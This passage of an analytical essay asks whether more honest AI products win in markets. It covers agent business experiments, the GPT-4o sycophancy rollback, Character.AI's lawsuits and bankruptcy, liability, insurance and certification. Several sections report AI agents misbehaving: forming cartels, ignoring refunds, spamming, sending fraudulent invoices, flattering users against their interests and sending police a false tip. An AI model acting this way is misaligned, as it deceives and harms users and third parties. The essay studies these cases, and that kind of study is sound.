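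Selection can therefore favour cooperation if agents know each other's records, though the result depended heavily on which model was used. Vallinder and Hughes used the same model for every agent in a group, so they didn't test whether cooperative agents would survive among rivals built to exploit them. Generosity is also not quite the same as honesty, since an agent can hide a lie more easily than a refusal to give.

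The vending runs give weaker evidence about reporting. Opus 4.8 sometimes gave up on a cartel because it feared punishment, while Opus 5 ignored refund requests after reasoning that there was no clear penalty. These were different models, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference. Andon could easily test the effect of enforcement by having management investigate some reports and fine the agent at fault, which would raise λ above zero.

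### Agents with real money

Outside a simulation, other people can already act against a dishonest agent. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models a computer and $300 and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that service providers blocked them. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

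None of the seven earned anything. The researchers cancelled the false invoices immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the fraud would have been profitable. The service providers limited one agent's spam without a court order.

At the end of November, Andon Labs used real money to run *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules set a minimum standard for every competitor by banning unsolicited sales messages and requiring easy refunds.

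All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. A business selling same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. In 77 hours, hardly any customers had time to come back or warn others, so a business could not have earned much from a good reputation.

In the simulated markets, the more honest agents neither displaced their rivals nor consistently lost to them, and GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. Because k·b and λ·h were both close to zero, the result depended on c, and the agents differed enough in skill to hide any profit they lost by being honest.

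## Flattering chatbots and Character.AI: user demand and lawsuits

Some chatbot users prefer the less ethical product for its own sake, whereas people who bought cheap matches or caged eggs put up with the harm to get a low price. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to. A more honest chatbot can therefore lose customers even if it costs no more to run. Sycophancy is the system's behavior, but the developer decides how to train the system and which version to release.

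### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within four days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

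Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 8.5 on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.5. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.25 to 7. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, but a modest change in them could put the flattering answer ahead.

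The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and style, and the company had no sycophancy test that could hold up a release. OpenAI went with the users' ratings despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

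OpenAI withdrew the update after two days of watching early use and reading users' feedback, without a court or regulator forcing it to. Its response to the feedback suggests that people dislike flattery once it becomes obvious, though milder flattery can go unnoticed for longer. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block the launch of models that behave badly, even if users rate them well. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that one default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

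### The removal of GPT-4o

Some of those users became attached to GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and soon made GPT-5 warmer.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. That is probably hundreds of thousands of people, and it may understate the demand because users on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. Most people apparently accepted the new default, so a company as large as OpenAI could disappoint the rest without much harm to its business, but a smaller company could make a business out of serving them.

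### How people judge a flattering adviser

The protests show that some people were fond of one model, but they could have had many reasons, including its style and habit. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used experiments to isolate the effect of flattery.

They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 percent more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. One of the models was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was already flattering users before the April update.

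Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel |
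|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The figures compare people who got approving replies with people who got critical ones. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. About 75 percent of those who got a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who got an approving one. Approving replies therefore harm users by worsening their judgement, and also cause an external harm to the friend or relative who never receives an apology.

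People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. A warmer, more human tone made no clear difference to quality ratings or to people's willingness to return, so an honest chatbot may not be able to offset its disadvantage by being friendlier.

The experiments probably exaggerate how much a developer would lose by making its chatbot honest. In the live conversations, the instructions told the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2025, an earlier version under the same title). An honest adviser would agree with users who were right, and would presumably annoy fewer people than one told to disapprove of everybody.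 The experimenters left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

Participants also spent no money and had only one short conversation. Someone who relies on a flattering chatbot for a year may lose a friend by following its advice. They may then trust the chatbot less, but only if they realise the advice was to blame.

### Why better information may not help the honest seller

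In most of the earlier cases, a buyer would pay at least slightly more for a product they believed was safer. If people enjoy flattery, b in the inequality is negative. Suppose a user would pay 2 less per month for a chatbot they believed was honest, and the honest chatbot costs 1 more to run. If the user fully believes it is honest (k = 1), it wins only if its rival has to pay more than 3 in damages per user. If the user doesn't believe it at all (k = 0), damages of just over 1 are enough, so advertising honesty in this market drives customers away.

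A free, honest chatbot is at an even greater disadvantage because it cannot lower its price to make up for blunt advice. This is Dewatripont and Tirole's exception, in which more competition makes conduct worse. Because developers train models on users' ratings, users' preference for flattery can also make a model more flattering before anyone has decided to sell flattery.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that people know they are being flattered. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", about as often as they did the non-flattering one. Many may have wanted a fair opinion and thought they had one. If so, a label that exposed flattery could make b positive. The experiments did not test such a label, but they did tell some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a human. People trusted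 the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market alone is unlikely to fix sycophancy, and suggest that regulators require tests for it before release. Their evidence supports the conclusion about the market better than the suggestion about testing, because they did not study how developers respond to regulation.

### Character.AI and the lawsuits over minors

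Character.AI built a business on chatbots that people enjoy talking to. Two former Google engineers founded the company, and its service opened in 2022. Users create characters or talk to ones that others have made, including imitations of celebrities and fictional figures. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In a lawsuit against it, the Kentucky Attorney General said it had more than 20 million monthly users and quoted its marketing claim that "Characters are good at pretending to be real".

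In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar cases. Kentucky alleges in its complaint that the service encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation and exposed minors to sexual content.

Under this pressure, the company stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The parties did not publish the terms, so other companies could not learn how much they would have to pay over a similar death.

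Adult users also noticed changes. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes new content filters, age checks, many more advertisements and a replacement model that one user called "lobotomized". Character.AI made some of these changes in response to regulators and lawsuits, and others to save or earn money.

### Why the company failed

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from his court declaration that can be used to judge how much the lawsuits mattered.

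| | Millions of dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Revenue in its best month | 5.3 |
| Loss as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

In 2026, Character.AI spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and staff alone. Even without any lawsuits, and with every month's revenue matching its best, it would have lost more than $4 million a month. The same figures imply that its other expenses, including lawyers, came to no more than about $5 million a month. The company told the court that its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

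The lawsuits may have hurt Character.AI beyond its legal bills. Age checks and filters probably drove some users away, and the many claims against the company may have deterred investors. Koebler points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also have high computing costs but have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising. OpenAI has also been sued over a teenager's suicide and has stayed in business, so a company with willing investors can survive such lawsuits. Character.AI's running costs would probably have put it out of business on their own, and the lawsuits made a rescue less likely.

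People were still paying for AI companions, but mostly from companies other than Character.AI. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. That is about $50 million a month, and Character.AI's best month was roughly a tenth of that.

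### The service after the sale

In early December the company chose a buyer for its app, brand and AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million, about 3 percent of the company's value in 2023. Disney, which had demanded that the company stop using Disney characters, is paying another $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's technology. A bankruptcy court still has to approve both deals, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

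The service is to continue, and adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, but accounts belonging to under-18s will not pass to the buyer. State attorneys general had asked for more than this, demanding in a notice to the court that any sale address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that a draft contract in November included none of their nine conditions.

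The main bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's payment brings the total to $44.7 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, so unless it has other assets, it cannot pay all its creditors in full. Anyone with an unpaid injury claim has to share the available money with landlords, suppliers and lenders.

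Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually acquire the assets free of the old company's debts, though the details depend on the court's order. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that an investment fund set up the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, in November. The buyer will be liable for harm the service causes from now on, but as a new company with one asset, it may have little money to pay claims. The bankruptcy wiped out most of the original company's value but left the product on the market, with new limits on who may use it.

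### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Most injury claims in American law rest on negligence. The injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. For example, a company that skipped a $1 million test was probably negligent if the test would have removed a 10 percent chance of a $50 million injury, which is an expected harm of $5 million.

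A seller can be liable for a product that was defectively made or designed, or that lacked a necessary warning. In many states, a person who claims a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A more honest chatbot already on sale could be that alternative. An ethical company that shows a safer design is practical can therefore raise its rival's legal risk (λ in the inequality), even if it wins no customers.

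Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The case ended in a settlement, so no higher court reviewed that decision.

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, even if it was careful. In many places, for example, a tiger's owner must pay if the tiger hurts someone, even if the owner took precautions (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction*).

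The choice between negligence and strict liability can decide which product is cheaper to provide. Suppose a flattering chatbot does $6 of harm per user despite industry-standard testing, while an honest one costs $3 more per user and does no harm. Under negligence, if a court accepts standard practice as reasonable care, the flattering chatbot's maker pays nothing for the harm and its product stays $3 cheaper. Under strict liability, the maker pays the $6, which makes the honest chatbot $3 cheaper.

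### The case for strict liability in late 2026

Interest in strict liability grew in October 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had misbehaved on other people's websites. One of Anthropic's agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. Someone harmed by such an agent would struggle to prove negligence, because the company holds the evidence about how the agent was trained and tested. Under strict liability they would not have to prove it, and developers would have a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

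The injured person must still discover the harm and prove what caused it. Kahn notes that Anthropic seems to have found these incidents only recently, while searching old logs, and that it told the governments involved months after the events. If victims in the example above recover damages for only one harm in ten, the flattering chatbot's maker pays 0.6 instead of 6, and its chatbot is again cheaper by 2.4. Courts could multiply damages by ten to make up for undetected cases, but then a few victims would receive far more than they lost.

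Harm is especially hard to trace to flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 50 out of 100 people did not admit fault after an approving reply, compared with 25 out of 100 after a critical one. So about 25 of those 50 would not have admitted fault after a critical reply either. For any one of the 50, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is about 50 percent, and a civil court normally requires more than that. A company could therefore damage thousands of friendships without losing a case. Strict liability is much better suited to a hacked website or a physical injury.

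It also depends on the company's ability to pay. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million, but since the developer can't pay more than it owns, it expects to pay only $50,000. In effect λ is 0.005, even if the developer is legally liable for all the harm. Small companies would have an advantage over large ones that could pay in full, and a large company might move risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance.

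Kahn lists three drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it might hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last could happen because a developer that must pay for whatever its customers do with a model may prefer to run the service itself so that it can control the risk.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for liability. Their developers cannot see how people use them or withdraw them once others have copies. If developers had to pay for every misuse, many would stop releasing these models. That may be the right result for a model that makes serious cyberattacks easy, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned of a wave of security problems from such models. But a developer that gives its model away keeps very little of the benefit. Under the formula from Choi and colleagues' race model, if users gain 99 for every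 1 the developer earns, the developer should pay for only a hundredth of the harm. Full strict liability would then block many releases that do more good than harm. Limiting liability to severe harms or to the most capable models would avoid some of this, though developers with few assets or beyond the courts' reach could still ignore the rule.

More honest chatbots did not displace flattering ones, although OpenAI replaced its own most flattering model and lawsuits helped push Character.AI to restrict minors' use. Displacement failed because b is negative for users who enjoy flattery and λ·h stayed too small to outweigh it.

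## Insurance and certification: from steam boilers to AI agents

Insurance lets a company with few assets pay for a large disaster. It can also make products safer. An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to inspect them, charge the careful ones less and turn the dangerous ones away. Buyers who know nothing about the products can then find the safer one by comparing premiums.

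Insurance can also make people careless, since someone who is insured has less reason to prevent a loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers prevent more losses than this carelessness causes. Steam boilers are one of the oldest cases where insurers may have done so.

### Boiler explosions and the Hartford company

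In the 1850s, boilers exploded in the United States at a rate of almost one every four days, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB. Many factory owners regarded explosions as acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two.

After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association to inspect boilers, but it did not pay for losses. A British company combined inspection with insurance in 1859, and businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the first American boiler insurer in 1866.

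Hartford at first charged 1 to 1.5 percent of the insured sum a year, so $4,000 of cover for a plant with two boilers cost $40 to $60. Boiler insurers spent about half their premium income on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, from the industry's fiftieth anniversary in America. Factory owners were paying for an engineer's visits as much as for compensation. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects, of which 22,077 were dangerous.

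Suppose a bad boiler has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding each year and a good one a 1 in 2,000 chance. An explosion costs the owner $20,000, and the good boiler costs $20 a year more. The expected loss is $40 a year for the bad boiler and $10 for the good one. An insurer that can tell them apart will charge $30 less to cover the good boiler, making it $10 a year cheaper overall. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge the same for both, and the bad boiler remains $20 a year cheaper.

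### The boiler code becomes law

In 1888 Hartford drew up boiler standards, and the manufacturers' association adopted them a year later, but nobody had to follow them. In March 1905 an old backup boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof, and burning coals set fire to the wreckage. ASME's *Engineering History* puts the toll at 58 dead and 117 injured. According to the New England Historical Society, the courts found the company not liable, so λ in the inequality was close to zero even for a disaster of this size.

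Massachusetts published boiler rules in 1908, and other states followed with their own. A manufacturer selling nationwide had to satisfy all of them. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a single code. Its committee included manufacturers, professors, a steel producer and an insurance engineer. Most states later wrote the code into law.

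California did so from 1917. It accepted an insurer's inspection in place of its own, and it required a report of every cancelled policy so that owners who lost their insurance could not escape notice. Western manufacturers had feared that eastern ones would take over the market. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, one of the state's safety engineers, reports that California's largest manufacturer instead built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and that they were 30 percent cheaper. Wartime demand may explain some of the growth. Even so, a common standard can reduce the cost gap (c) as well as make safety easier to see.

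### How much credit insurers deserve

The number of boiler explosions kept rising for decades after Hartford began work. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported at the time that the company had counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. Cook writes that by the early 1900s, 300 to 400 boilers exploded violently each year, killing 400 to 500 people. But factories were also installing many more boilers. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the number in use at about 100,000 by 1890, so the risk per boiler may have fallen even as the number of explosions rose.

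Accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed nine Americans in 1998 and 21 in 1999, according to ACHR News' *Report cites causes of boiler accidents*. Over the preceding century, boilers got better steel, welded joints and automatic controls, and many factories switched to electricity, so it's hard to isolate the effect of insurance. Comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones would not solve this problem, because careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance.

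Steamboats had become much safer before Hartford existed. Figures in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) imply that explosions per person-mile on the western rivers fell by about 80 percent between the late 1820s and around 1850. One reason was a new pump. Older pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, so boilers ran low on water at the dock. A federal safety law of 1852 then had a large effect, and the explosion rate over the next five years was about 70 percent lower than over the previous five. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research into why boilers exploded may have helped more than regulation.

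Railway locomotives are further evidence that law could work without insurers. Their boilers were mostly uninsured, and Fitch noticed fewer explosions after the federal government began to control their design and inspection. Britain, by contrast, had no regular state inspection of factory boilers, as *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* explains, yet Fitch believed that boilers hurt fewer people there than in America. Private inspection may have helped, although Fitch himself attributed the difference to American haste and rapid growth.

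Insurers contributed most clearly by training inspectors, keeping records of defects and writing standards that engineers and states could build on. The law then applied to owners who would never have bought insurance.

Fire insurers did something similar for electrical goods. In 1894 they backed a testing laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL tests samples of a product and then visits the factory to check that later units match the samples. Insurers, building inspectors and shops came to demand UL's mark, so a manufacturer without it had trouble selling even to people who had never heard of UL.

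### Why AI is harder to insure

Boiler insurers had plenty of accidents to learn from, and one explosion rarely caused another elsewhere. An insurer with 10,000 boilers, each with a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in a given year, could expect about 20 explosions a year and would usually see between 11 and 29. The risk is different if 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the model has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a fault that harms them all. An insurer covering them all would still average 20 claims a year, but it would get none in nearly every year and 10,000 in a year when the fault occurred.

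*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable. Insurers don't know how often losses will occur or how large they could be, and they can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or what precautions they take.

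Boiler inspectors could also look for the danger directly. In February 1869 Hartford's staff examined 84 boilers from the inside and tested 18 with water under pressure, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. But inspectors couldn't see cracks where two plates overlapped. California therefore required the oldest boilers with overlapping plates to be strong enough for 5.5 times their working pressure, compared with 4.5 times for recent ones. Nobody knows how to calculate a similar safety margin for an AI agent.

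*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for AI insurance, is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors can audit how a company manages its AI and stress-test the safeguards. This should work best for common failures, such as leaking customers' data, because testers can repeat the same test many times. If an agent passes 1,000 independent trials in a row, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. An agent that handles a million requests could still fail up to 3,000 times, and the trials would probably miss a disaster that happens once in a million requests. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did in the test, and that its developer hasn't updated it since.

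### Who covers AI losses in 2026

Most business insurance policies now in force were written before generative AI spread, and CSIS says they generally cover losses from it. That may soon change. In 2026, more than 60 American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from future policies. By April, regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests.

A few insurers, by contrast, are offering AI cover. In June the specialist insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines. Munich Re, which owns HSB, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI before they offer cover. But these policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

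An insurer's refusal doesn't stop the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Refusal could do much more harm to businesses that use AI, since many customers won't deal with an uninsured supplier. CSIS argues that an activity without insurance is effectively banned for many companies.

A blanket exclusion may slow the use of AI, but it gives no one a reason to choose a safer or more ethical product. Hartford covered good boilers and turned away bad ones, whereas an insurer that excludes all AI treats a careful developer's agent the same as a reckless one's.

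Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that will never have to pay for a harm doesn't need to insure against it. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) raise this objection to relying on insurance alone.

Trout concludes that the market won't produce the right kind of insurer for frontier AI (the most capable models) unless governments step in. He proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer they own jointly. With no competitors, that insurer would not need to underprice the risk to win business. No developer could meet the requirement with an insurer of its own. The scheme would exclude routine accidents, because customers and courts already punish those more reliably. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting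 Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, so his employer could gain from such a law, although it did not fund the research.

Cyber insurance is the nearest recent precedent, and people disagree about what it achieved. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard practice. CSIS agrees that insurers' demands shaped corporate security, but adds that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a good way to verify what customers told them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more doubtful that insurance can make AI safe.

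### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certify

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, mainly concerns the conduct of companies that develop or use AI. To be certified, a company must have an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and audit itself. Outside auditors check that it does these things, but they don't measure how often its chatbot misleads users, and the standard sets no failure rate that would disqualify a product.

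AIUC launched the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents in 2025, which comes closer to testing how the system behaves. Auditors review the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take harmful actions. They repeat these tests at least every three months, which matters because agents change often. The certificate covers a particular agent, but not how another company trained the underlying model. Buyers also can't use it to tell which of two certified agents fails less often.

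Buyers are only beginning to demand either certificate. Microsoft requires ISO/IEC 42001 from some suppliers of AI systems, and a customer that large can spread a standard even if consumers don't know about it. But when a purchasing department requires a certificate as a condition of sale, suppliers may treat it as paperwork. There is little evidence yet that certified AI products sell for more or take customers from uncertified ones.

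### Whether labels change what people choose

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested what people would pay for a privacy label. Their 610 participants could take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins, or share personal data with an AI and get a basket worth 35. If the data leaked, a seller would later charge them 30 coins more. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a lottery instead of a data leak.

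When people knew the odds, about half used the AI whether or not a leak was possible. When the odds were vague, 56 percent of the lottery group used it, compared with 34 percent of those whose age, gender and income might be leaked. Vague privacy risks therefore drive customers away from an AI product, and a credible label might bring some of them back.

Participants then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins to them, the difference between the two baskets. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for verified privacy.

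The bids are weaker evidence than they look. Participants could bid anything from 0 to 30, so people who picked numbers at random would also have averaged 15. The lottery group bid about as much to avoid the lottery as the others did to avoid a leak, so most of the bid probably reflects the money at stake rather than privacy. The amounts were also small, since 15 coins were worth only 30 cents. Finally, participants knew the label was perfect, so the result is an upper bound, as Erlei and colleagues acknowledge.

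A more realistic label had less effect in *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025). The 520 participants, all in Germany, imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser should invest. Some were offered software certified by TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars. Others were offered software with formal verification, a mathematical proof that it would always respect the client's attitude to risk. The rest were offered either software with no such assurance or a certified human adviser.

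| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no assurance | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| Certified software | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| Formally verified software | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Certified human | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

The differences in both money and trust between the three kinds of software were too small to distinguish from chance. Answers varied so widely that the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of a few thousand euros. The description of the certified adviser also warned that certification did not ensure it worked correctly, which was unlikely to encourage trust. Learning that the adviser had made or lost money affected trust far more than its credentials did.

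A proof is the strongest assurance software can have, but most people can't judge what it is worth, so they have to rely on whoever vouches for it. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom use or build AI at work, and found that their trust in a label depended heavily on who issued it. One participant called a sample label consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true".

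### Restaurant hygiene grades

A label can be much simpler than a proof. In 1998 Los Angeles County began posting hygiene grades in restaurant windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants' scores rose and diners paid more attention to hygiene. Revenue increased by about 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C.

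Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed this in 2019, using better data. A large salmonella outbreak had raised illness in Southern California before the grades were introduced, and the apparent improvement came from the outbreak ending. Inspectors may also have been generous to restaurants just short of an A, since scores slightly above 90 became much more common than scores slightly below 90. The grades changed where people ate, but it is uncertain whether they made anyone healthier.

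The grades had advantages that AI certificates lack. Every restaurant had to take part, so a bad one couldn't avoid posting a grade. Diners saw the grade when they chose where to eat, and they were protecting their own health, which makes b larger than it is for harm to strangers. The county's inspectors didn't depend on the restaurants for future work.

### Certifiers who overlook problems

Most certifiers depend on the companies they check. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, so a strict auditor could expect to lose customers. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had some factories checked by randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that broke the pollution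 limit, and the factories then polluted less.

An insurer that inspects what it covers has a better incentive to inspect carefully, because it pays when its inspector misses something. This is the best argument for tying AIUC-1 to insurance. But the incentive stops at the policy limit, so an insurer that covers an agent for up to $25 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $25 million or $25 billion.

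Other certifiers check a company's paperwork but not its product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone until French state inspectors caught it in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system for years without testing the implants, and PIP hid the silicone before the certifier's announced visits. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 could fail the same way, since a company can keep excellent records about a deceptive model.

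Safer boilers displaced dangerous ones, mostly through imitation. Inspection raised k, a common code reduced c, and the law compelled owners who remained unpersuaded. Certified AI products have at most a niche so far, because k stays low as long as inspectors can't reliably tell safer systems from more dangerous ones.

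## Robotaxis: Waymo, Cruise and Tesla

A car's safety is easier to measure than an AI agent's, but carmakers long doubted that buyers cared about safety. In 1956 Ford advertised a safety package called Lifeguard. Stronger door latches and a less dangerous steering wheel came as standard, while padded dashboards and seat belts cost extra. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and the industry concluded that safety did not sell cars.

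That conclusion is doubtful. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before, and the whole market shrank in 1956. Ford built about 3 percent fewer cars that model year, while Chevrolet built about 8 percent fewer. Few buyers paid extra for seat belts, but Ford does not seem to have lost many sales because of the campaign.

Ford's buyers also had to rely on the company's claim that its cars were safer. The US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979 and later turned them into star ratings. American insurers started their own tests in 1995, and a European programme followed in 1997. One of the first European tests gave the Rover 100, a small British car, a single star. Sales collapsed and Rover stopped making it within a year, though the design was already 17 years old. Most carmakers improved their cars instead, so the ratings led mainly to imitation. They raised the credibility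 (k in the inequality) of claims about a kind of safety buyers already valued, because it protected the people in the car.

### How Cruise lost its permit

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi, and much of the harm it can do is to people outside it. Three American companies have competed to run them: Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet; Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM); and the electric carmaker Tesla. This section judges the conduct of each AI system by its crash record and the conduct of its developer by what the company tells regulators about crashes.

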